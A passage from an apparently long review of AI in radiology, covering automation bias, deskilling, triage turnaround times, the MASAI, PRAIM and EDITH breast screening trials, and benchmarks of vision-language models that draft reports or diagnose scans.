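Dratsch suggested safeguards to RSNA in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including showing how confident the AI is, teaching users how it reaches its answers and making sure they feel responsible for their own decisions. The confidence display is the easiest to add, but Agarwal's experiment gives reason to doubt that it is enough. The radiologists in that experiment saw a probability for every finding, 50 practice examples and an explanation of the system's accuracy, but the middling probabilities still made them perform worse.

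Another proposal is that radiologists should form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists assessed every patient without AI first. The team found no effect of reading order on diagnostic quality, so forming an opinion first probably does not correct how radiologists combine it with the AI's. It may still stop them from skipping their own search of the image.

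Manufacturers can also change the software, and Taib and colleagues recommend setting its threshold to reduce missed cancers, since their readers coped better with false marks than with misses. But a lower threshold produces more marks, which are associated with longer reading times. In an editorial on the study, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna recommended that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. A software update can reduce a system's accuracy, and radiologists used to good results may not notice.

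### Deskilling and the training of residents

Automation bias affects the scan a radiologist is reading. Deskilling would last longer, and it would matter most when the software failed or when a doctor moved to a hospital without it.

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced software for finding polyps. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later group. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for some of the difference. Colonoscopy also requires the doctor to steer a camera while searching, and it is unclear whether skill at reading still images would decline in the same way.

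Pathology is a closer comparison, because pathologists also interpret images. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that AI assistance could lead to serious diagnostic errors and that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. Like the radiology experiments with inexperienced readers, this study provides evidence of over-reliance during the task, but none of them followed trainees for years to see whether AI had changed what they learned.

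Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, uses "never-skilling" for the concern that residents, doctors in specialist training, might never acquire a skill that older radiologists already have. Radiologists learn what disease looks like by reading thousands of normal and abnormal scans and finding out why they were wrong. If AI handles the difficult part from the start, residents get less of this practice. Wu recommends that they interpret each image first and then see the AI's answer, as they would a second reader's. This is Wu's opinion, and Wu calls for studies of AI's effects on trainees, but it is reasonable and requires little except time. Busy departments will be tempted to save that time by skipping the separate first reading.

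In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, also recommends that residents read scans before seeing the AI's results and write down every disagreement with the AI. After a year, the notes would show where the software fails in that department, which no published study can. Pesapane thinks residents should learn to notice when they are reading faster than usual, because people cannot see their own automation bias.

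AI could also improve training. Most of a resident's daily cases are routine, so residents can easily go without seeing rare diseases. According to Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026), researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York used AI to track which diseases residents saw each day. The system was more than 90% accurate at identifying gaps and suggesting the diseases residents still needed to see. The study shows that residents saw a wider range of diseases, but not that they became better at diagnosing them.

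### Whether triage shortens the wait

Even if AI does not make radiologists more accurate, it might get urgent results to patients sooner. Triage software only reorders the worklist, so the time it saves depends on the length of the queue, and it saves hardly any when only one scan is waiting. If ten scans are waiting and three radiologists share them, taking six minutes per scan, the last scan waits about 20 minutes, and moving it to the front removes most of that wait.

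Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), from the FDA and the University of Chicago, tested this reasoning in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They examined 11,252 chest CT scans of patients with suspected lung clots, taken before and after an academic medical centre installed triage software from the Israeli company Aidoc. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who did have clots.

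During working hours the average fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Scans of all types arrived about every 2.2 minutes during working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, so queues were probably longer during working hours. A simulation based on queueing theory had predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to what the centre observed. This agreement makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison of two periods, though the team excluded almost a third of the original scans because their recorded times were impossible.

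Results from other hospitals look contradictory until one considers how long patients were waiting:

| Scans | Average time without AI | Average time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected lung clots, working hours | 68.9 minutes | 46.7 minutes |
| Suspected lung clots, other hours | 44.8 minutes | 42.0 minutes (not significant) |
| Lung clots at another hospital | 52.1 minutes | 44.0 minutes (not significant) |
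| Lung clots found by chance on scans for other reasons | 7,772 minutes (median) | 148 minutes (median) |
| Brain haemorrhage, Alabama | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

The wait fell most, from more than five days to about two and a half hours, for patients whose doctors did not suspect a clot and whose scans were not urgent. Another hospital found no significant change for clots of this kind.

The pattern was the same for brain haemorrhage. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* compared 1,829 head CT scans that Aidoc's software had flagged for bleeding with 6,894 that it had not. On average, radiologists opened flagged scans about 10 hours sooner than unflagged ones for outpatients and 38 minutes sooner for inpatients. There was no significant difference for emergency patients, whose scans already go near the front of the queue.

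The Alabama study in the table is less encouraging, and its design was stronger because the researchers planned it before collecting the data. It covered 9,954 head scans of 7,371 patients, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* Enesco reports in *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* that average time to a report was practically unchanged and that specificity was 99.3% with AI and 99.8% without. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, the radiologists alone were also more accurate than the AI alone.

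A faster report is useful only if treatment starts sooner or the patient does better, and most of these studies measure neither. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* cites a study in which the time to a report fell from 67 minutes to 59 and patients' length of stay fell by 46 minutes. Getting the report 8 minutes sooner can hardly explain all of that reduction, so the hospital may have changed something else at the same time.

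### Why detection tools can slow reading

Langlotz said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage algorithms "can slow radiology down" in some ways, because radiologists have to track down every detection and decide whether it is real.

The maker of the Chicago software reported a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 89.9%, and 15% of the centre's scans for suspected clots were positive. At those rates, the software would correctly flag about 136 of every 1,000 scans and wrongly flag about 86. The radiologist has to look at those 86 carefully enough to be sure that there is no clot, and ruling out a clot can take longer than confirming one.

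Measured effects on reading time are modest. In Agarwal's experiment, AI slowed radiologists by 4%, or about seven seconds on an average reading of 2.8 minutes. The 12 radiologists who read mammograms with Transpara took as long as they did without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time in the British study was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Some of that difference may arise because the software puts more marks on mammograms that are harder to read anyway.

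Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that speed stayed the same in the hospital system they followed. The number of scans rose by 16%, the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' mortality did not change. If the total and the number per radiologist cover the same scans, far fewer radiologists must have been reading them by the end, so a change in staffing could explain each radiologist's higher output as well as AI could. Tools that draft the report are a more direct attempt to save time because they do work that radiologists would otherwise do.

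## 2020 to 2026: AI in breast screening programmes

In European breast screening, software could save radiologists' time by picking out the mammograms that need only one reader instead of two, which is a more direct saving than faster reading. Older detection software failed in clinics, so the newer systems need to pass a harder test, based on how many women are later found to have a cancer that screening missed.

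### How the Swedish trial used the score

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in south-west Sweden. Only 172 declined to take part, and the image archive assigned the other 105,934 to two groups at random. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score decided how radiologists read it:

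- Scores 1 to 7: one radiologist read the mammogram, knowing the score.
- Scores 8 and 9: one radiologist read it, then switched on the software's marks and looked again.
- Score 10: two radiologists read it in this way.
- The highest 1% of scores: the two radiologists also had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, and only radiologists could recall a woman, so MASAI did not test autonomous reading. The software gave no score for 0.7% of mammograms, which two radiologists read as usual. In both groups, radiologists could take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

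Showing the score to radiologists invites automation bias, and the researchers did so on purpose. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, expected that radiologists who knew cancer was rare among low scores would raise fewer false alarms there, and that they would look harder at high scores. Their safety analysis, which covered the first 80,000 women, shows how unevenly the score spread the cancers:

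| Score | Women in the AI group | Cancers found at screening | Mammograms read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The 490 women with the highest 1% of scores had 136 of the 244 cancers. But the table counts only cancers that radiologists found. A radiologist who read less carefully after seeing a score of 3 might have missed others, which would appear later as interval cancers.

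### Fewer readings, more cancers

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) added results on interval cancers.

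| | AI group (53,043 women) | Two radiologists (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, including those at consensus meetings. Lång's team did not measure the time saved, but estimated from the first 80,000 women's results that it came to 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, at 50 readings an hour. That probably overstates the saving, because most of the readings avoided were of low-scoring mammograms, which tend to be quick to read.

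Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI (95% interval 9% to 51%) and raised only seven more false alarms. They recalled just 39% of the women with the highest 1% of scores, so they were not simply following the software. The increase had been 20% in the safety analysis, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists improved as they got used to the system. Chance probably contributed too, because the detection rate without AI fell from 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women to about 4.6 in the last quarter of the trial, which practice with AI cannot explain. The rate with AI in that quarter was about 7.2. Both last-quarter rates come from subtracting the early counts from the final ones.

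### Interval cancers and the 12% claim

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The precision of this ratio depends mostly on the number of interval cancers. On a logarithmic scale its standard error is approximately

√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

and the 95% interval is ln(0.88) ± 1.96 × 0.15, which converts back to ratios from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers, with no difference and with 18% more. If AI made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

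The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the smaller workload, which in a group of this size would mean about 19 more women with a cancer that screening had missed. The upper end of the confidence interval, 1.18, was just below the limit of 1.20, so the AI-supported method was non-inferior. The result did not show a reduction in interval cancers, because the interval was not entirely below 1.

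Many reports announced a reduction anyway, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. ecancer, an oncology news site, went further and reported a 12% fall in breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening, although interval cancers are only some of those diagnoses. *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Lund University, gives the two interval cancer counts, 82 and 93, but no confidence interval for the difference. HealthDay (2026) correctly reported a non-inferior rate, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, from an expert panel, describes the reduction as non-significant.

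A real 12% reduction in interval cancers is plausible. Better reading can prevent an interval cancer only if the earlier mammogram showed signs of it. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 31%. If that is roughly the largest reduction better reading could achieve, 12% would be a large part of it. But at MASAI's interval cancer rates, a trial would need about 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

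Newer software may not help much with interval cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. It gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older one.

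The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the kinds with a worse outlook, including 38 larger than 20 millimetres against 48, and 43 of the more aggressive subtypes against 59. Gommers and colleagues report these counts without testing the differences. By the same calculation as above, the ratio for aggressive subtypes could lie between 0.49 and 1.08. The counts are encouraging but too small to establish a benefit that the total did not show.

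The increase in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity is calculated from the same counts, with interval cancers treated as missed, and was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without. Most of the increase comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Even with 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78.4%. The benefit of the higher sensitivity therefore depends on what kinds of cancer the 76 extra ones were.

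### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have troubled the woman. She may have surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed, so researchers infer how often it happens from the types of cancer found and from what happens later.

| MASAI | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| In situ cancers (still confined to the ducts or lobules) | 68 | 45 |
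| Invasive, grade I (slowest growing) | 100 | 67 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 |
| Invasive, grade III (fastest growing) | 35 | 29 |
| Larger than 20 mm, found at screening | 44 | 48 |
| Larger than 20 mm, interval cancers | 38 | 48 |

Hernström and colleagues emphasise that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase (three cases in each group). About half of the extra in situ cases were high grade and likely to become invasive. The older software had a much worse record, as it mainly added in situ cancers. Still, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, and some of those may have been harmless.

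If the extra cancers were dangerous ones found early, large cancers should eventually become rarer. The last two rows add up to 82 large cancers with AI and 96 without, which is consistent with this, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The next round of screening would be a better test of whether AI led to overdiagnosis. The trial randomly assigned women to two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, including interval cancers. The 65 extra women either had a cancer that would otherwise have been found later or were overdiagnosed. If the cancers were found earlier, radiologists should find correspondingly fewer in the AI group at the next screening. Lång's team expects later rounds to show whether the high detection rate was a one-time effect of introducing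 a more sensitive method.

### The German study and its selection problem

PRAIM, a study in the German screening programme, was more than four times as large as MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some members of the team worked for Vara, which makes the AI software used in the study.

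Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose between an ordinary image viewer and Vara's. Vara's software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. Its "safety net" covered the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unremarkable, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Because the alert appeared only after that judgement, it could not influence the radiologist's first search. The researchers placed a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used Vara's viewer.

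The radiologists could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they chose a viewer. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. Eisemann and colleagues call the result "severe selection bias" and changed their analysis plan because of it.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose AI has no effect on radiologists. Of 10,000 mammograms, 6,000 are tagged normal and show no cancer, and 1.5% of the other 4,000 show cancer. Two radiologists use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged mammograms and 40% of the others.

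| | Tagged normal | Not tagged | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 4,800 | 1,600 | 24 | 3.75 |
| Read without AI | 1,200 | 2,400 | 36 | 10 |

In the example, AI appears to make radiologists miss most cancers, although it has no effect. The researchers corrected for this with overlap weighting, which uses the estimated probability *e* that a given set of radiologists would use the AI viewer for a mammogram with a given tag. Each mammogram read with AI gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and each one read without AI gets a weight of *e*. After weighting, each of the four groups in the example counts as 960 mammograms, and there are 14.4 cancers with AI and 14.4 without. The rate is then 7.5 per 1,000 in both cases, which removes the false difference.

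In the real data, the unweighted detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, a difference of 8%. After weighting they were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same in both groups. More than half of the 17.6% increase therefore comes from the weighting. It makes sense that weighting raised the difference, because the radiologists' habit had moved suspicious mammograms into the control group. The result changed little when the team adjusted for age and breast density. But weighting can only balance what researchers have recorded, so it cannot correct for a radiologist who switched viewers because of something in the image itself.

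The safety net provides a rough check that does not depend on weighting. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Eisemann's team writes that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. The true gain is probably somewhat below the one extra cancer per 1,000 women that the weighted analysis gives. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had tagged normal.

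PRAIM raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. Ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues had no interval cancer figures to help assess this concern and expected to need two to three years of follow-up.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The team calculated that the detection rate would hardly have changed if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Vara now has a certificate for software that clears mammograms on its own.

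### Other designs

In ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI system all assessed every mammogram, and the researchers compared the combinations. AI with one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Because the combinations were compared on the same women, the results did not depend on differences between groups of patients. However, the radiologists knew that a colleague would read each mammogram too, so the study cannot show how they would behave as the only human reader.

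A Hungarian study of 15,953 women used AI as an extra reader after the radiologists. This found additional cancers but did not reduce the number of readings. In a Spanish study of 11,998 women, two radiologists who used AI found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary mammograms, against 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. They also recalled slightly more women. The study is weaker evidence than MASAI because it relied on a historical comparison.

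AI can also select women for MRI. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a randomised trial in which software scored mammograms that radiologists had already passed as normal. Women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial, which offered an MRI scan to a randomly chosen half of them. Its main outcome is advanced cancer within 27 months, a more meaningful measure than the number of cancers found. This approach may reduce interval cancers more than better reading of mammograms can, because MRI can reveal tumours that a mammogram does not show.

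Some programmes began using AI before the interval cancer results were available. According to Lund University's release, many Swedish regions are already introducing the method, and ScienceBlog reports that Danish programmes also use AI, mainly because they are short of radiologists.

### How far the Swedish results carry

All the mammograms in MASAI came from one manufacturer's machine, and one version of one AI system scored them. Sixteen radiologists at a single centre read them, 14 of whom had more than five years of experience. The trial did not record ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists most of these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). PRAIM is reassuring on some of these points, since its machines came from five manufacturers and its radiologists varied much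 more in experience, but it used different software in a different way.

The results are harder to apply in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. MASAI's AI group needed about 1.15 readings per woman, fewer than the 2.07 in the control group but more than the one reading usual in American clinics. An American clinic that copied the Swedish method would add work, because 7% of its mammograms would need a second reader.

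Such a clinic might still find more cancers with AI. Lång and colleagues cite a review in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 than single reading. If one Swedish radiologist with AI does better than two without it, that radiologist probably also does better than one without it. But MASAI had no group with a single unaided reader, the comparison an American clinic would need. Swedish radiologists in the trial also recalled only about 2% of women, while the American radiologists in Lehman's study recalled about 9%. Radiologists who already recall that many women may react differently to a high AI score.

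### The British trial

The largest trial so far, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is to include nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave its start date as April 2025, but recruitment began in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026).

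News reports have mostly described EDITH as a test of whether AI can replace one of the two readers. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets out three groups of equal size, with a target of 660,000 women in total:

| Group | How the mammogram is read |
|---|---|
| Control | Two human readers |
| AI as second reader | One human reader, then AI |
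| AI triage | AI first, then one human reader if the likelihood of cancer is low and two if it is high |

At least one person reads every mammogram in all three groups. If the readers disagree, one or more additional human readers arbitrate. In the triage group, a mammogram with a very high AI score always goes to arbitration.

The trial assigns whole clinic days, rather than individual women, to its groups. This is easier to organise, but women at the same clinic on the same day may resemble one another, and the analysis has to allow for that. The researchers randomly assign one AI product to each centre. Towards the end, they will also run the products on the same stored mammograms and compare their accuracy by type of machine, age, ethnicity and breast density. This should address several of MASAI's gaps. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* explains how women can opt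 out.

The two main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI, and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. Since a programme can find more cancers by overdiagnosing more women, the first results will not be enough to show that AI helps patients. The researchers will also count interval cancers over three years, the usual gap between screenings in Britain, and cancers found at the next screening. These counts will help to separate earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

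The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, welcomed the trial but warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Under the registration, recruitment ends in November 2028 and the main analysis follows, before the interval cancers are known. Recruitment started about six months later than planned, and according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it is expected to take three years. The last women recruited would then finish their three-year follow-up in late 2032.

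## 2023 to 2026: Models that describe any scan and draft the report

Transpara gives a mammogram a score, and a radiologist decides what to do about it. From about 2023, radiologists could also use vision-language models, which write text about a scan. They can answer a question, name a diagnosis or draft the whole report. This is much closer than a score for one disease to the complete reading that the 2016 forecasts implied.

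### From pixels to sentences

A classifier like CheXNet has one output for each finding on a list that its developers chose. The 14 labels in ChestX-ray14 do not include fractures, so a network trained on that dataset cannot report a broken rib, however obvious it is.

A vision-language model joins two networks. An image encoder divides the scan into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers that summarises its contents. The developers then convert these lists into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model receives the scan as if it were a stretch of text, followed by any real text, such as the reason for the examination. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole report is the product of these steps:

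P(report | scan) = P(word 1 | scan) × P(word 2 | scan, word 1) × P(word 3 | scan, words 1 and 2) × …

Developers train the model on scans and the reports that radiologists wrote about them, adjusting the weights to make the radiologists' words more probable. Nobody has to label the scans, and the model can learn about any finding that appears often enough in the reports. The model can also use other information a radiologist would want. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer, describes a model that drafts X-ray reports from the images, earlier scans and the clinical context.

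In this formula, each word depends on the earlier words as well as on the scan, so a model can get better at predicting reports without getting better at reading images. After "The lungs are", for example, the word "clear" is likely whatever the scan shows, because so many reports contain that sentence. The usual training method also gives no special weight to the words that matter most, such as the "no" that distinguishes "no pneumothorax" from "pneumothorax".

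Draft reports are harder to test than a classifier's scores. A hospital can adjust a classifier's threshold, and researchers can calculate its AUC. A draft has no threshold because it either mentions a finding or leaves it out, and two correct reports may share few words. *RadMatch* (2026) uses a language model to match the findings in a draft with those in a radiologist's report, and counts misses separately from unsupported claims. By this method, models that draft CT reports did worse than a fixed template describing a normal scan. The template misses every abnormality but invents none, so the drafts must have lost more through false claims than they gained through correct findings.

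### Radiology's Last Exam

General-purpose models did badly at first on *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, a test from Ashoka University in India (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025). The team collected difficult cases from radiologists at several institutions. Two experienced radiologists chose 50 of them (24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays), each with one clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The team kept the cases private so that developers could not train on them.

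Four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five models gave a single diagnosis for each case. An exact answer scored one point and a partly correct one half a point. The models answered each case three times through their public web pages.

| Reader | Accuracy on the 50 cases |
|---|---|
| Qualified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
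| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Letting GPT-5 reason for longer hardly helped. In a separate run, it scored 25% at low reasoning effort and 26% at high, although average time per case rose from 10 to 66 seconds. This suggests that its main problem was failing to see abnormalities. One patient had a ureterocele, a swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it and described cysts in kidneys that were normal. It also made reasoning mistakes, such as listing the signs of over-inflated lungs on a chest X-ray and then calling the image normal.

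The test is a poor guide to performance in ordinary work, in which most scans are easier and radiologists know the patient's history. A month earlier, Morton had reported in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* that the best model in another study, which used exam-format questions, performed about as well as expert radiologists. The low scores on Radiology's Last Exam were also out of date within two months. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the same team reported that Google's new model scored 51% on the 50 cases through the web page and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, both higher than the trainees' score.

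A second version followed in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models. It also measures whether a reader knows when to leave a case to someone else. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each reader rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who is always fully confident and is right with probability *p* can therefore expect this share of the available points:

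p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Under this rule, confident guesses raise the score only if more than half of them are right. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, which a fully confident reader would get by being right about 75% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, which corresponds to being right about 69% of the time.

On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came first among the models and nearly equalled the radiologists. Most of the remaining gap in scores is due to overconfidence, and the researchers say that several models would have scored much better by guessing less. The open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. The test included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro but not GPT-6 Astra, which the company has released since.

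*ABRA* (2026) tested whether ten models could operate an image viewer as a radiologist does, rather than only name a diagnosis from a chosen image. When the test supplied the correct findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking lesions and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. Without that help they scored 0.02 and 0.03, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25. The models could use the software but did poorly at finding and outlining lesions themselves. They did better at assigning BI-RADS categories, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.64 without help.

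These models are particularly weak at detecting small findings. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports on six vision-language models not specially trained to find nodules. The best found 27% of the nodules in a set of 247 X-rays, and another found one nodule out of 154.

### Drafts against radiologists' reports in an emergency department

In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared AI drafts with the reports that radiologists had written during real shifts. They used chest X-rays from 478 patients who had come to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or breathing problems and had a chest CT on the same day. Five models wrote a report for each X-ray without seeing the patient's history or earlier scans.

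Three chest radiologists then rated all the reports in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. They used RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology developed for checking colleagues' work. Its worst grade is for a miss that is both unacceptable and clinically significant. They also judged whether each report was usable as it stood or after minor edits, and whether it contained a hallucination. The team defined a hallucination narrowly, as information that could not come from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, so reporting a pneumonia that was not there would count as an error on the other scales.

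| Report written by | Ratings with the worst grade | Usable, with minor edits at most | Hallucination | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 5 words |
| AIRead (Soombit.ai) | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 10 words |
| MedGemma (Google) | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 275 words |
| MAIRA-2 (Microsoft) | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 19 words |
| MedVersa (Harvard) | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 46 words |
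| Lingshu (Alibaba) | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 32 words |

AIRead's reports received the worst grade less than half as often as the radiologists' reports. AIRead was the only commercial product in the comparison, and two members of the research team belong to the company that makes it. That is a reason to want an independent repeat of the study, although the blinded ratings make simple favouritism harder.

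The blinding was probably imperfect, because a rater who sees a five-word report next to one of 275 words can guess which came from a busy Korean emergency department. The radiologists may also have been below their best. Residents wrote most of the reports until February 2024, and then a national strike by trainee doctors left senior radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. The pattern was similar for both groups, so inexperience alone does not explain it. The comparison shows that a good draft can match or beat a hurried report on a common type of scan, but not how it would compare with a report by an unhurried specialist who knew the patient's history.

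Clearly written reports were not necessarily accurate. The raters found the language clear in 88.0% of ratings for Lingshu and 78.1% for the radiologists, yet Lingshu had by far the most serious misses. Its reports mentioned none of the nine cases of pneumothorax that CT had shown. No model found any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, though these are often hard or impossible to see on an X-ray.

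### Correct answers without the scan

A model that has learned which words usually follow others might answer many questions correctly without using the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They used five open-weight vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a classifier that received only the image.

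One text-only model, a version of MedGemma, scored 55.3%, higher than two of the models that had the X-ray, Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%) and LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%). It did best, at 91.8%, on a group of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, because it answered "yes" nearly every time.

Accuracy hides this because most cases have the same correct answer, just as a reader who calls every screening mammogram normal scores well because few show cancer. A model that always answers "yes" would score only 50% on the average of sensitivity and specificity, but that average does not show what a higher-scoring model based its answers on.

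Lotfinia's team therefore changed the image and kept the question. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient who had the same label for the finding, and then with one from a patient who had the opposite label. A model that reads the X-ray should keep its answer after the same-label swap and change it after the opposite-label swap. The team measured image use as the difference between two shares:

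image use = share of correct answers changed by the opposite-label swap − share changed by the same-label swap

A model that ignores the image scores zero, whatever mixture of "yes" and "no" it prefers.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Answers changed, opposite label | Answers changed, same label | Image use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
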